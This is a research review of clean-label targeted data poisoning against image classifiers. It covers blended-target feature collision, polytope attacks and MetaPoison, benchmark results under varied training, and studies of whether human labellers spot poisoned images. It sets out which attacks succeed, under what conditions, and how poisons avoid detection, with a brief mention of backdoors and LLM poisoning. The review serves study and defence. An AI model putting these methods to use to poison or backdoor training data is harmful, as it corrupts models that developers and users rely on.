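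Part of this gap may come from targets that clean networks already misclassify. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairings of target and base class, the clean network gave the target the attacker's label. The study removed these pairings from a later analysis but does not mention removing them from this comparison.

Its feature collision experiment avoids the problem by using only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. With a frozen network, feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the least consistently classified targets and 1.2% of the most consistently classified ones. Shafahi and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for their airplanes.

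Choosing targets by the network's final confidence may miss many easy ones, because its predictions for an image can fluctuate for many epochs and still end with near-total confidence in the right answer. One study tested airplanes as targets and birds as bases, comparing two groups of targets that clean networks classified with more than 99% confidence on average at the end of training. Gradient matching succeeded 90.5% of the time on the group whose predictions had been less consistent during training and 46.8% of the time on the other.

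Adding more poison makes up for only part of the difference between hard and easy targets. When the study raised the poisoned share of the training set from 1% to 5%, the success rate on the hardest targets rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. The easiest targets changed label 70% of the time with a share of only 0.1%. Success also depends on the base class. For birds, the average success rate ranged from 60% to 84% across base classes.

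How consistently networks classify a target during training is only a limited guide to its vulnerability. The large gaps in attack success come from comparing the most and least consistently classified targets. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between this score and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. On TinyImageNet, the pattern disappeared, and in one test it reversed. Gradient matching succeeded there on 65.6% of the most consistently classified targets and 25% of the least. The study suggests that 500 training images per class are too few for the networks to fit this dataset well, which makes their predictions during training too noisy to indicate which targets are vulnerable.

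## How the result depends on the way the classifier is trained

Shafahi and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments on one small network, trained in one way. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the attack still works after ordinary changes to that training. The figures below come from the 2021 revision of their 2020 preprint unless otherwise noted.

They first reproduced the original experiment. Each trial used one of ten pretrained copies of the small AlexNet variant, a random target, a random base class and 50 random base images. They blended the target into every base image at 30% opacity, then optimised each blend for up to 1,200 rounds to bring its features close to the target's. They then trained all layers for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 with the poison included. The network classified the target as the base class in 92 of 100 trials.

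That is far above the 53% and roughly 60% that Shafahi and colleagues found with 50 poison images, and the benchmark study does not explain why. The choice of classes accounts for only part of the gap, since airplanes and frogs alone still gave 80%. The longer fine-tuning (20 epochs instead of ten) and the heavy distortion of some poison images may also have contributed.

The next experiments changed one part of the set-up at a time, again with 100 trials for each change. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of trials.

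| Change to the set-up | Success rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85–97% |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam | 42% | 32–52% |
| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD | 51% | 41–61% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 1–10% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 1–10% |
| Pretraining on a separate dataset | 16% | 9–25% |
| Target mirrored left to right | 7% | 3–14% |

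### Augmentation and the optimiser

Adding normalisation and augmentation to the pretraining cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 42%. Normalisation rescales the pixel values so that each colour channel has a standard average and spread. Augmentation slightly alters the training images each time the network trains on them, in this case by random mirroring and cropping. Most people who train image classifiers do both, but the original experiment omitted them.

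This measures the combined effect of normalisation and augmentation. In the clean networks, normalisation alone raised accuracy from 74.0% to 74.5%, and adding augmentation raised it to 82.4%, which suggests that augmentation accounted for most of the effect.

Schwarzschild and colleagues do not explain the fall. The more likely explanation seems to be that augmented pretraining produces features that depend less on exact pixel positions, and a network that classifies the target more confidently before any poison is added. A less likely one is that mirroring and cropping move the faint target around, so that it no longer lines up with the real one. That would require the victim to augment the poison images too, and the study describes adding augmentation to the pretraining.

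Results for feature collision against a frozen network fit this second explanation. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, the clean network gave the base class an average probability of 14% for targets that later changed label and 1% for those that did not. If better pretraining leaves fewer targets with uncertain classifications, the attack's average success rate should fall.

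The other change was to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam adapts the step size for each weight, while SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one step size for all weights. The blended attack succeeded slightly more often with SGD (51%) than with Adam (42%), though the difference could easily be chance. The benchmark study states that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison, which was true of another attack it tested but not of this one. If the difference is real, it may come from how well the networks fitted their data. With augmentation, the Adam networks classified only 90% of their training images correctly, compared with 99% for SGD, and a network that fails to fit some ordinary training images may also fail to fit some poison images.

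### A larger network, known or unknown

The attack succeeded in only 4 of 100 trials when ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network from 2016, replaced the small AlexNet. Some of those successes may not be due to the poison. A ResNet-18 trained without augmentation misclassifies about 13% of CIFAR-10 test images, so a randomly chosen wrong label will match its prediction about 1.4% of the time. If the random draw included images that the network already misclassified as the chosen label, one or two of the successes would have happened without the poison.

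The study concludes only that results depend heavily on the architecture. The attack's weaker performance on ResNet-18 fits Shafahi and colleagues' suggestion that a larger network might learn to tell the target from the blends, but nobody checked this by plotting the ResNet-18's features for the poison images. Another possible explanation is that the optimisation settings came from the AlexNet experiments, and 1,200 rounds with the same step size may not bring the features close enough on a different network. The ResNet-18s were also pretrained with SGD instead of Adam, although that change did not visibly weaken the attack on AlexNet.

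In the unknown-network test, the attacker prepared the poison on AlexNet and the victim used a ResNet-18. The success rate was again 4%. The test can't show how much not knowing the network weakens the attack, because the attack had already failed on ResNet-18 when the attacker knew the network.

The test comes close to testing plain blending on a larger network, because its poison images still contained the target at 30% opacity and the optimised changes, made for AlexNet, probably had little effect on ResNet-18. The overlay was not enough for the attack to succeed. Quiring and Rieck's more encouraging results with visible blends came from a small network.

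The standardised benchmark in the same study provides better evidence on networks the attacker does not know. The attacker knows a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes differ from those in CIFAR-10. The victim freezes a network and trains a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. Feature collision succeeded in 22% of trials when the victim used the attacker's network and in 7% when the victim used one of two other architectures. With 250 poison images, the rates were 93% and 17%.

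The 2021 appendix still lists the first pair as 16% and 3.5%, the figures from the 2020 preprint. The benchmark's web page, published by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, gives 22% and 7%.

Knowing the victim's architecture but not its weights helps the attacker only a little. The preprint by Schwarzschild and colleagues includes a test, later dropped, in which the victim used a second ResNet-18 with different weights. With 250 poison images, the attack succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 17% for other architectures and 93% for the attacker's own network. This makes sense for feature collision, since the attacker matches the features of one particular set of weights.

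### Pretraining on other pictures

In the original experiment, the victim pretrained and fine-tuned on the same CIFAR-10 images. People usually fine-tune a network that was pretrained on different data, so Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried networks pretrained on CIFAR-100. The attack succeeded 16% of the time, and they conclude that proper transfer learning "may be less vulnerable".

However, this test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18. The 16% is higher than the 4% for a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. One paragraph of the 2020 preprint includes both the claim that the attacks perform better with real transfer learning and the claim that most of them perform worse. The revised version includes only the second claim. Both comparisons are confounded because the CIFAR-100 networks had also been trained with augmentation.

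Pretraining on other classes could plausibly help the attacker, because the network then has to learn to tell birds from dogs during the poisoned training, whereas a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 has already learned to do so. No experiment in the study isolates this effect.

### Frozen layers, trainable layers and training from scratch

The preprint also compared a frozen network with one whose layers could all change, in the benchmark setting with 2,500 training images. These are the success rates of feature collision when the attacker knew the pretrained network:

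| Poison images | Only the final layer trains | All layers train |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 4% |
| 50 | 23% | 9% |
| 100 | 59% | 12% |
| 250 | 93% | 32% |

The 2021 version raised the first figure for frozen features to 22% and left out the right-hand column. The pattern agrees with what Shafahi and colleagues saw in their small network. When the features are not frozen, training can pull the poison images away from the target.

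Training from scratch stopped the attack almost completely. With 500 poison images among 50,000, feature collision succeeded in none of 100 trials on ResNet-18, one on MobileNetV2 and three on VGG11. Most of these successes could be ordinary mistakes that an unpoisoned classifier would also make. The attacker had prepared the images on a trained network, but the victim's network started from random weights and developed different features.

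The benchmark limits every pixel change to 8, and a 30% overlay exceeds that limit wherever the two pictures differ by more than about 26. The benchmark results therefore cover feature collision with little or no visible blend. They do not show how well a full 30% overlay would work against a classifier trained from scratch.

### A mirrored target

Schwarzschild and colleagues used the mirroring test to find out whether poisoning could hide a physical object, such as the attacker's own car, which would look different in each photograph. They mirrored the target because they couldn't take new photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10. They treat the resulting 7% as an upper limit for heavily changed images.

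The experiment measured the effect of a mirror flip. The claim about new photographs extrapolates from that result and could be wrong in either direction. Mirroring moves nearly every pixel, while very few might move between two pictures from a fixed security camera. A new angle, however, changes the object's shape in the image as well as its position.

The victim's network in this test was trained without mirrored images, so its training did little to make it classify the target and its mirror image alike. A network trained with mirroring might give both the same label, right or wrong. Successful attacks could then work on the flipped target more often, although fewer attacks would succeed in the first place.

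### Why a percentage is a poor measure of the attacker's budget

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the poisoned percentage is informative on its own by keeping it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. They ran this test in the original fine-tuning set-up, with about 50 trials per size, and in the benchmark setting with a frozen ResNet-18.

| Training images | Poison images | Fine-tuned AlexNet | Frozen ResNet-18 |
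|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 47% | 14% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% | 23% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 18% |

The success rate rose with the size of the dataset on AlexNet but fluctuated without a trend on the frozen ResNet-18. Over the same range of sizes, the success rate of another attack in the study fell from 100% to 26%, and that of a third rose from 6% to 92%. Two papers that tested the same attacks, one on 500 images and the other on 50,000, could therefore rank them in opposite orders, even if both poisoned 1% of the images.

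For a fixed number of poison images, the success rate also depends on the size of the training set. On the frozen ResNet-18, 250 poison images gave a success rate of 93% in a training set of 2,500 images and 14% in a set of 25,000. The extra clean images probably constrain the final layer more, which makes it less likely to put the target on the wrong side of the boundary. In contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 poison documents were enough for language models across training set sizes.

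Two figures in the benchmark study are hard to reconcile. In the reproduction of the original experiment, 50 poison images among 50,000 gave 92%. In the dataset-size series, 500 among 50,000 gave only 78%, although the set-up was supposed to be the same and the attacker had ten times as many images. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, and the study does not discuss it. The gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact values in the AlexNet column.

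The result also depends on whether the attacker adds images or alters existing ones. The benchmark includes the 25 poison images in its total of 2,500, so each replaces a clean image. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* points out that replacing clean images makes an attack notably easier than only adding poison images, because it also reduces the amount of clean data.

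To estimate how much of a class an attacker could realistically poison, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 14 of the dog pictures but only 5 of the frog pictures. An attacker who controlled one such website would often be unable to poison 10% of the base class, the share the benchmark allows.

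### Vision transformers and large pretrained encoders

All of these networks are convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare them, or large pretrained encoders, which turn images into features for other programs to use. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a blended target on either.

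Most of the closest recent work studies backdoors. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) includes an attack called "Blended" in its tests on pretrained encoders, but this is the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues with changed labels, and the default encoder is a ResNet-18. *CBV* (2026) poisons vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. It uses clean labels, but the attacker still needs a trigger in the input. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) plants a backdoor in a pretrained vision encoder, and the backdoor becomes active when the victim fine-tunes the encoder. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* studies targeted attacks without triggers. It attacks ResNet and VGG classifiers and includes a first exploration of attacks on diffusion models, which generate images. It leaves foundation models, large networks pretrained for many uses, to future work.

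In the older results, feature collision worked best when the encoder was frozen and only a final layer was trained. Developers often train this way using a published encoder, which gives the attacker the exact weights. But the attack with a 30% overlay had almost no effect when all layers of a ResNet-18 could train, so a victim who fine-tunes the whole encoder may be much safer.

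## Blend strength and what a human labeller can see

A stronger overlay should help the attacker, but it also makes the picture look stranger. If the labeller discards the picture or gives it another label, the attacker gains nothing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, note that most attacks on image classifiers are supposed to escape the human eye, but that very few papers have tested this on people. "Invisible" is also an ambiguous word, because it can answer any of these questions:

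- Would a labeller who sees only this picture give it the base-class label?
- Would the labeller notice that somebody has tampered with it?
- Could an auditor who has the target image find the poison images made from it?

A blended-image attack can be clean-label and still look obviously wrong. Someone who has to pick one of ten categories will still label a dog with a faint bird across its chest as a dog. The same person might call the picture a double exposure if asked about it, and an auditor holding the bird photograph would probably recognise the bird. How much the odd look matters depends on the labeller's job, since someone paid only to pick a category may have no way to report a strange picture and no reason to try.

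### Overlays of 20%, 30% and 50%

Shafahi and colleagues show poison frog images with an airplane blended in at different opacities. They write that 30% overlays on CIFAR-10 images are "often hard to recognize" and that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly label these images as frogs, but that a 50% overlay is noticeable. Elsewhere they say, a little more cautiously, that overlays of up to 30% go unnoticed for some target images.

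The researchers made these judgements themselves from their own 32×32-pixel pictures, which they didn't show to labellers. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. People who know that a picture of a frog contains an airplane will find it more easily than a stranger would, but people who designed an attack may also overestimate how well it is hidden.

The success rate fell when they lowered the opacity from 30% to 20%. They show this only as curves and give no success rate for 50%. Even counting the failure that Huang and colleagues reported at zero opacity, there are results at only three opacities, which is too few to show where the attack starts to work or whether it keeps improving above 30%.

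The overlay is much harder to see with some pairs of classes than with others. Shafahi and colleagues found that dogs with a bird blended in looked cleaner than frogs with an airplane blended in, and the attack on birds also succeeded more often. An attacker who can choose the base class may therefore be able to make the overlay less visible and the attack more successful at the same time.

Schwarzschild and colleagues are less convinced that the images look clean. The unrecognisable cat in their paper came from this method, and their reproduction used the same 30% overlay. A cat image that keeps 70% of the weight should usually still look like a cat, so the optimisation that follows blending probably caused much of the distortion. The method doesn't limit how much optimisation can change a single pixel, so "30% opacity" describes only the starting image, and the finished poison image can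 look much worse.

### How far a blend moves the pixels

Many papers define "clean" by a pixel bound instead of by what people see. A blend of strength γ changes a pixel value by at most 255γ, which happens where one picture is black and the other is white.

| Opacity (γ) | Largest possible change | Difference between the two pictures above which the change exceeds 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.1 | none |
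| 0.03 | 7.7 | none |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 16 |

At 30% opacity, a pixel value can change by about 76 out of 255. To stay within a bound of 8 for every possible pair of pictures, the opacity γ can be at most 8/255, or about 0.03. For one particular pair, the limit is 8 divided by the largest difference between matching pixel values. If that difference is 100, γ can go up to 0.08. Most pairs of photographs have a dark spot in one where the other is bright, so in practice the limit is usually closer to 0.03, about a tenth of the 30% opacity that Shafahi and colleagues used.

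Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the fine-tuning experiment, then repeated it with poison images made under a bound of 8. The attack's success rate fell from 92 of 100 trials to 7 of 100. They conclude that attacks like this one are much less threatening when the poison images actually have to look clean.

The fall from 92% to 7% does not isolate the effect of making the overlay invisible, because the bound limits more than the overlay. The bounded version drops the penalty for distance from the base image and instead clips every pixel value to within 8 of its value in that image after each round.

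The effect of the clipping depends on which image is the base image. If it is the unaltered frog, clipping weakens both the overlay and the optimised changes, and either loss could explain the failure. This reading seems more likely because the study describes the base images as clean. But the study also describes adding the overlay to each base image before the optimisation starts. If the base image is the blended frog, the overlay stays at full strength and the bound limits only the optimised changes. The 7% would then mean that a 30% overlay mostly fails without large optimised changes, which would fit poorly with Quiring and Rieck's results for visible blends. Limiting the overlay and the optimised changes separately would show whether the failure comes from weakening one or both.

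The study also reports that the bound significantly weakened every attack it tested. But Convex Polytope's success rate fell only from 88% to 80%, which could be chance in 100 trials. That attack uses no overlay, and its victim trained only the final layer. Feature collision had also worked under a bound of 2 when the features were frozen. A tight bound therefore seems to weaken attacks most when all layers can change, which is the case blending was meant to address.

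### What makes an overlay stand out

The opacity γ sets only the upper limit of the change. How much the overlay shows at a given spot depends mostly on the contrast between the two pictures there. Suppose γ is 0.3 and a white airplane wing with a pixel value of 230 lies over dark leaves with a value of 40. The blended value is 0.3 × 230 + 0.7 × 40 = 97, which makes the leaves more than twice as bright. Where pale sky at 220 lies over a pale wall at 200, the wall changes only from 200 to 206, which nobody will see.

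Blending in a target image at 30% opacity also reduces the base image's contrast to 70% of its original level. If the target is a plain surface, there is no second shape to notice, but the picture looks slightly washed out.

Shapes and textures also affect how visible the blend is. An overlaid edge is easy to see on a smooth background and hard to see in grass or fur, which already have many small edges. If the bird sits where the dog sits and has a similar outline, most of its edges will fall near the dog's. This may be partly why the bird-dog images looked cleaner. Airplane photographs often have a bright, plain sky and a long straight wing, and neither blends well into a frog among leaves. Shafahi and colleagues report the difference without explaining it, so this explanation is a guess.

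Resolution also affects what a labeller can see. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and a person has to enlarge it to see any detail. A faint wing three pixels wide looks much like the blur and blockiness already in these images. ImageNet photographs are usually cropped to 224×224 before training, which gives 49 times as many pixels. At that size, a viewer can recognise an overlaid bird from its beak, eye or feathers. Claims about 30% overlays on CIFAR-10 therefore shouldn't be carried over to photographs of ordinary size. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a network trained on full-size photographs and describe their poison images as visually indistinguishable from the base image, but they made those images without an overlay.

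The last factor is how many poison images a person sees together. They all contain the same target in the same position, so a labeller who could easily dismiss an odd smudge on one dog would find it harder to dismiss on six. Shafahi and colleagues accept this, and say that an auditor who doesn't know the target and doesn't see all the poison images side by side is unlikely to flag them.

Whether this happens depends on which pictures the labeller sees together. Suppose an attacker puts 50 poison dogs among 5,000 clean ones, and someone checks the class in random order, 100 pictures to a screen. The average screen has one poison image, and about a quarter of the screens have two or more. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow 500 poison images when a network trains from scratch. With that many among 5,000 dogs, the average screen has ten. A labeller who sees all ten classes mixed together would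 see poison images much less often, but one who checks all the pictures from one website might see all of them in a row.

### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

A pixel bound is easy to compute and the same for everyone, which makes it useful for comparing attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues took their bound of 8 from research on adversarial examples, where it is a common convention that isn't based on measurements of what people can see.

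Two changes to an image can have nearly the same mean squared error (the average of the squared changes) and look completely different. Brightening every value in a 32×32 picture by 8 gives an error of 64, and brightening only ten pixels by 80 gives about the same. Few people would notice that the whole picture is slightly brighter, but a bright spot on a dark frog is hard to miss. A bound of 8 on the change to each pixel rules out the spot. But it allows both a random speckle of ±8 and a change of ±8 that traces the outline of a bird, and the outline is far easier to see on a smooth background. This may also be why Chen and colleagues found their coloured noise harder to spot than the cartoon.

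The common measures are also inconsistent with each other. Liu and colleagues computed 24 of them for a range of attacks. FGSM and PGD, two well-known methods for making adversarial examples, were both limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8, but the mean squared error was 59 for FGSM and 35 for PGD. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full 8, which gives an error close to the maximum of 64, while PGD changes many of them by less. A 30% blend of two pictures that differ by 60 everywhere would change each value by 18, giving an error of 324.

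Liu and colleagues then compared the measures with people's judgements. They report that some measures are useful guides for designing an attack, but a significant gap remains between measured image quality and what people notice. In a survey, Qiu takes a similar view of blended targets but doesn't test it. He argues that a higher opacity makes the attack easier for human experts to detect, and that choosing the right strength seems to need careful manual inspection because simple distance measures can't guarantee that the poison image looks like its base.

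### Whether people give the right label

The closest evidence comes from a study by Collins and colleagues, in which participants who weren't looking for an attack estimated the share of each class in blended images. The typical estimate followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The researchers link this to categorical perception, the tendency to see a mixture as more clearly one thing than it is. That would help the attacker, because people would tend to discount a faint bird blended into an image of a dog. However, estimates varied widely, and the curve differed between pairs of classes.

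The participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 1.

| Share of the fainter image | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |

A 30% overlay lies between the last two rows. People were somewhat less confident there than with a 10% overlay, but the drop is modest compared with the differences between participants (the standard deviation was about 0.2). They were rating their confidence in an estimate of the shares, which is harder than naming the main object, since someone can be sure a picture mainly shows a dog without knowing whether it is 60% or 75% dog.

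Confidence was much lower when both original images were hard to classify. An attacker should therefore start from an image that is unmistakably a dog.

In a small additional test, eight people could spread their answers over all ten classes, and some gave weight to classes that were in neither picture. This happened with an even blend of a horse and a ship, though only two people rated that image. If it also happens at a blend strength of 30%, a labeller might look at a dog with a faint bird in it and answer "cat". That label would be wrong but wouldn't help the attacker, who needs "dog". Eight people are far too few to estimate how often this would happen.

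No published study appears to have shown people single images with a blended target and asked them to choose a class without telling them about the blending. The evidence makes it likely that most 30% blends on CIFAR-10 would get the base-class label, but it doesn't support the "almost certainly" used by Shafahi and colleagues.

### Whether people notice tampering

In most studies with human inspectors, the attacks are backdoor attacks and the inspectors judge whether images have been tampered with. Nguyen and Tran's traffic-sign test covered blending and four other ways of hiding a trigger, with 2,000 answers for each method.

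| Alteration | Altered images accepted as genuine | Genuine images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blended trigger | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Pasted patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Artificial reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Slight warping | 38.6% | 17.4% |

People spotted blended triggers most often, even more often than an opaque patch. Warping, the researchers' own method, bends the picture slightly without adding anything to it. It also shows why pixel distance is misleading, since moving a sharp black-and-white edge by half a pixel can change the pixel values along it by more than 100.

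The poor result for blends is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because the test made the overlay easier to find than a blended target would be for an ordinary labeller. The participants knew what to look for, half of the pictures were altered, and the set also included the unaltered version of every altered sign. Traffic signs are also flat and standardised, so anything extra on them looks out of place, whereas a frog in undergrowth already has clutter around it.

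On the other hand, the paper doesn't state the opacity of the blended trigger, and if it was lower than 0.3, a blended target could be more visible than the trigger was. Participants also judged only whether each picture was genuine, so the test shows nothing about labels. Someone who spots an overlay on a stop sign will still call it a stop sign. The test does establish that trained people looking for blends can find nearly all of them, at least on simple pictures.

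Liu and colleagues' study is much larger, with more than 1,500 responses and 30,000 annotated images. They recreated 20 attacks on six datasets, including the Hello Kitty blend of Chen and colleagues and a clean-label backdoor attack that hides its trigger in optimised changes. They also separated situations that other studies combine. Some questions included the original image for comparison and others showed only the suspicious image, and the researchers distinguished between people who knew about such attacks and people who did not. A labeller is in much the same position as someone who did not know about such attacks and had no original for comparison.

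They conclude that most of the attacks make changes that people can see. This finding covers 20 very different methods, ten of which alter images only after training, so it can't serve as a detection rate for blends. But it is a reason to put little trust in an attack paper's claim of invisibility until somebody has tested it.

Two later studies found changes that people do miss. *Megatron* (2024), a clean-label backdoor attack on vision transformers, showed volunteers a clean image and its poisoned version side by side. On a scale where 5 means the two look exactly the same, more than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. When the volunteers had to say which image was altered, they were right less than 48% of the time for about half of the images, which is roughly what guessing would give. The summary figure doesn't show how much higher the rate was for the other half.

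The second study, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), asked 20 people to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five, with 200 groups per dataset. Although the researchers had told them what triggers typically look like, the participants chose wrongly about 80% of the time, which is the error rate of random guessing.

Both studies used optimised changes without an overlay, so they don't make a 30% blend any more plausible. If anything, the blend looks crude by comparison. The studies show that an altered image can pass a strict inspection, but the blended attack needs part of the target to be visible in the picture, and these newer methods leave that out.

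### When the auditor has the target

Shafahi and colleagues advise readers who want to judge their bird-dog images to look at one column of the figure and ignore the top row, which shows the targets. This is a reasonable way to see the images as a labeller would, but it also implies that the overlay is easier to find once you know what to look for.

An auditor would normally get the target only after the attack has worked, when somebody notices that the classifier labels a certain bird as a dog. The wrong label is the base class, so the auditor only has to search the dog pictures. At two seconds per picture, checking 5,000 of them takes a little under three hours.

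The error rates from the traffic-sign test give a rough estimate of what that search would find. If 50 of the 5,000 dog pictures are poisoned, an inspector with those rates would catch about 49 of them and also flag about 500 clean pictures, so fewer than one in ten flagged pictures would be poisoned. That is a poor result for someone who doesn't know the target, who would be throwing out about a tenth of the class on suspicion. An auditor who has the bird photograph can recheck the roughly 550 flagged pictures for the same bird in the same place. The rates for dogs would differ from those for traffic signs, and no published test appears to have given inspectors the target.

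Before the attack succeeds, the auditor does not have the target photograph. The target could be any picture the classifier might later receive, and it may be one that the attacker took and never published. The only visible clue is then one faint shape repeated across many pictures of the same class.

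## Replacing the visible blend with small optimised changes

An overlay puts part of the target into every poison image, which makes the attack work but also makes it visible. Later attacks were designed to keep the effect without the visible second image. Most of them use an optimiser to choose small changes that keep every pixel within a fixed bound of its value in the base image.

Poison images made without an overlay can still show the target. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) altered clean pictures of hooks until their features resembled those of a fish in several networks at once. One poison image ended up with a visible fish tail and another with almost a whole fish. They attribute this to the number of constraints. Each poison image has to match hundreds or thousands of features per network, and optimisation often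 does this by making the picture look like the target.

### Blending in a generator's latent space

An intermediate approach still blends two pictures, but not pixel by pixel. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), used a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z (a latent code) into a realistic picture. For each of two photographs they searched for the code whose picture came closest to it. They then averaged the codes:

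mixed image = G(τz₁ + (1 − τ)z₂)

Here z₂ is the code of the base image, and τ corresponds to the opacity. The generator renders the result as a single image, so a frog mixed with a small amount of horse looks like a slightly odd frog, with no second outline on top. Turner and colleagues found the images plausible up to about τ = 0.2. Even at τ = 0, the generated images differed noticeably from the originals because the generator can't reproduce every photograph.

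Their backdoor attack used a small black-and-white square as the trigger. With correct labels and no other changes, the square hardly worked. Even when they put it on 25% of a class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Mixing some horse into a frog image makes the frog harder to recognise, so the network has to rely more on the square. At τ = 0.2, this clearly raised the success rate once 6% of the class was poisoned.

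Small adversarial changes worked better than the generator. Turner and colleagues poisoned 75 airplane images, or 1.5% of the class, and report success rates above 70% at pixel bounds of 16 and 32, compared with almost zero for the square alone. The distortion was obvious at 32. They suggest that interpolation smooths out the features of both classes, while adversarial changes add a strong signal for a wrong class.

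None of this tests a blended target. The overlay attack needs pixels that line up with the target photograph, and a generator that redraws the bird would probably lose that alignment. A latent blend might still work against a frozen network, where only the features have to match.

### Surrounding the target in feature space

In a blend, each poison image is a weighted average that includes the target. Convex Polytope, the attack that Zhu and colleagues proposed, turns this around and makes the target a weighted average of the poison images, in feature space:

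f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + c₂f(p₂) + … + c_k f(p_k)

Suppose the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poison images' feature vectors, with weights c that are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose also that the final linear layer labels every poison image "dog". Then for any other class, the dog score minus that class's score is positive at each poison image. Because the layer is linear, this difference at the target is a weighted average of those positive values, so it is also positive and the target must be labelled "dog".

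The poison images span a region of feature space called their convex polytope. Conversely, if the target lies outside this region, a flat boundary separates it from all the poison images, and a final layer with that boundary could still classify the target correctly. No single poison image has to be close to the target, and Zhu and colleagues report almost no visible trace of the target in their poison images.

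They assumed that the attacker doesn't have the victim's network and trains m substitutes for it. The attack minimises

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

where i runs over the substitutes and j over the poison images. The division stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum.

In the main experiment, the victim froze a network pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a new final layer on 500 others, five of them poisoned ships. The targets were frogs. Convex Polytope reached success rates close to or above 50% against most of the eight victim networks, while feature collision never exceeded 50%. The paper's headline claim of "over 50%" success with 1% of the training set poisoned counts only those 500 images as the training set. The five poisoned images were 10% of the 50 ships in it. Zhu and colleagues also chose training settings that made the victim network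 overfit, which the argument above requires.

The attack almost always failed when all layers were trainable. Applying the objective at several network depths raised the success rate above 60% for architectures among the substitutes. GoogLeNet, which differs more from the substitutes, remained hard to poison.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that Convex Polytope has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the polytope. The victim's features differ slightly from the substitutes', so a target near the edge can easily end up outside. They therefore set every weight to 1/k, which puts the target at the centre:

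Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

This is looser than feature collision because only the average of the poison images has to match the target. In the same frog-and-ship setting, a version that averages several random draws of each substitute raised the average success rate by about 7 percentage points with frozen features and by about 27 when all layers were trained. The basic version took 47 minutes for 4,000 rounds against a frozen network, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope, which has to search for the weights.

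To check that centring was responsible, Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. More equal weights generally worked better.

The changes can be fairly small. In a shorter run with five poison images and frozen features, Aghakhani and colleagues got attack success rates of 42.5% with a bound of 0.1 on the change to each pixel, 33% with 0.03 and 4.5% with 0.01. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, those bounds are about 25, 8 and 3 on the usual 0–255 scale.

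### Looking ahead through training

Both polytope attacks need features that stay roughly where the attacker found them. A victim who trains from scratch has no such features yet. MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, starts instead from the result the attacker wants after training:

minimise L(t, base class; θ*(P)) over the poison images P

L is the loss, θ stands for all the network's weights, and θ*(P) are the weights that training produces from the clean data plus P. Solving this exactly would mean tracing the effect of every poison pixel through the entire training run, which is out of reach for deep networks. MetaPoison traces it through only two steps:

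1. Take a partly trained network and train it for two steps on clean and poisoned data.
2. Compute the loss of the target under the base-class label.
3. Work out how each poison pixel affected that loss through the two steps, change the pixels to lower it, and clip them to the bound.

Poison images optimised against a single network fit that network's current weights and fail on others. Huang and colleagues therefore average over 24 networks at different epochs. After each change to the poison images, every network trains for another epoch, and networks that reach the last epoch restart from random weights. The finished images have to work at many stages of training and from many starting points because the attack targets networks trained from scratch.

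With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials on networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the classes. Its success rate was 72% on ResNet20 with birds as targets and dogs as bases. Feature collision had a success rate of zero at every number of poison images tested.

The MetaPoison images changed each pixel value by at most 8, apart from a slight shift in colour. To compare the method with the overlay attack of Shafahi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues left out the colour shift and fine-tuned a pretrained network. In that setting, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poison images among 50,000 and no overlay, which was better than the result with a 30% blend.

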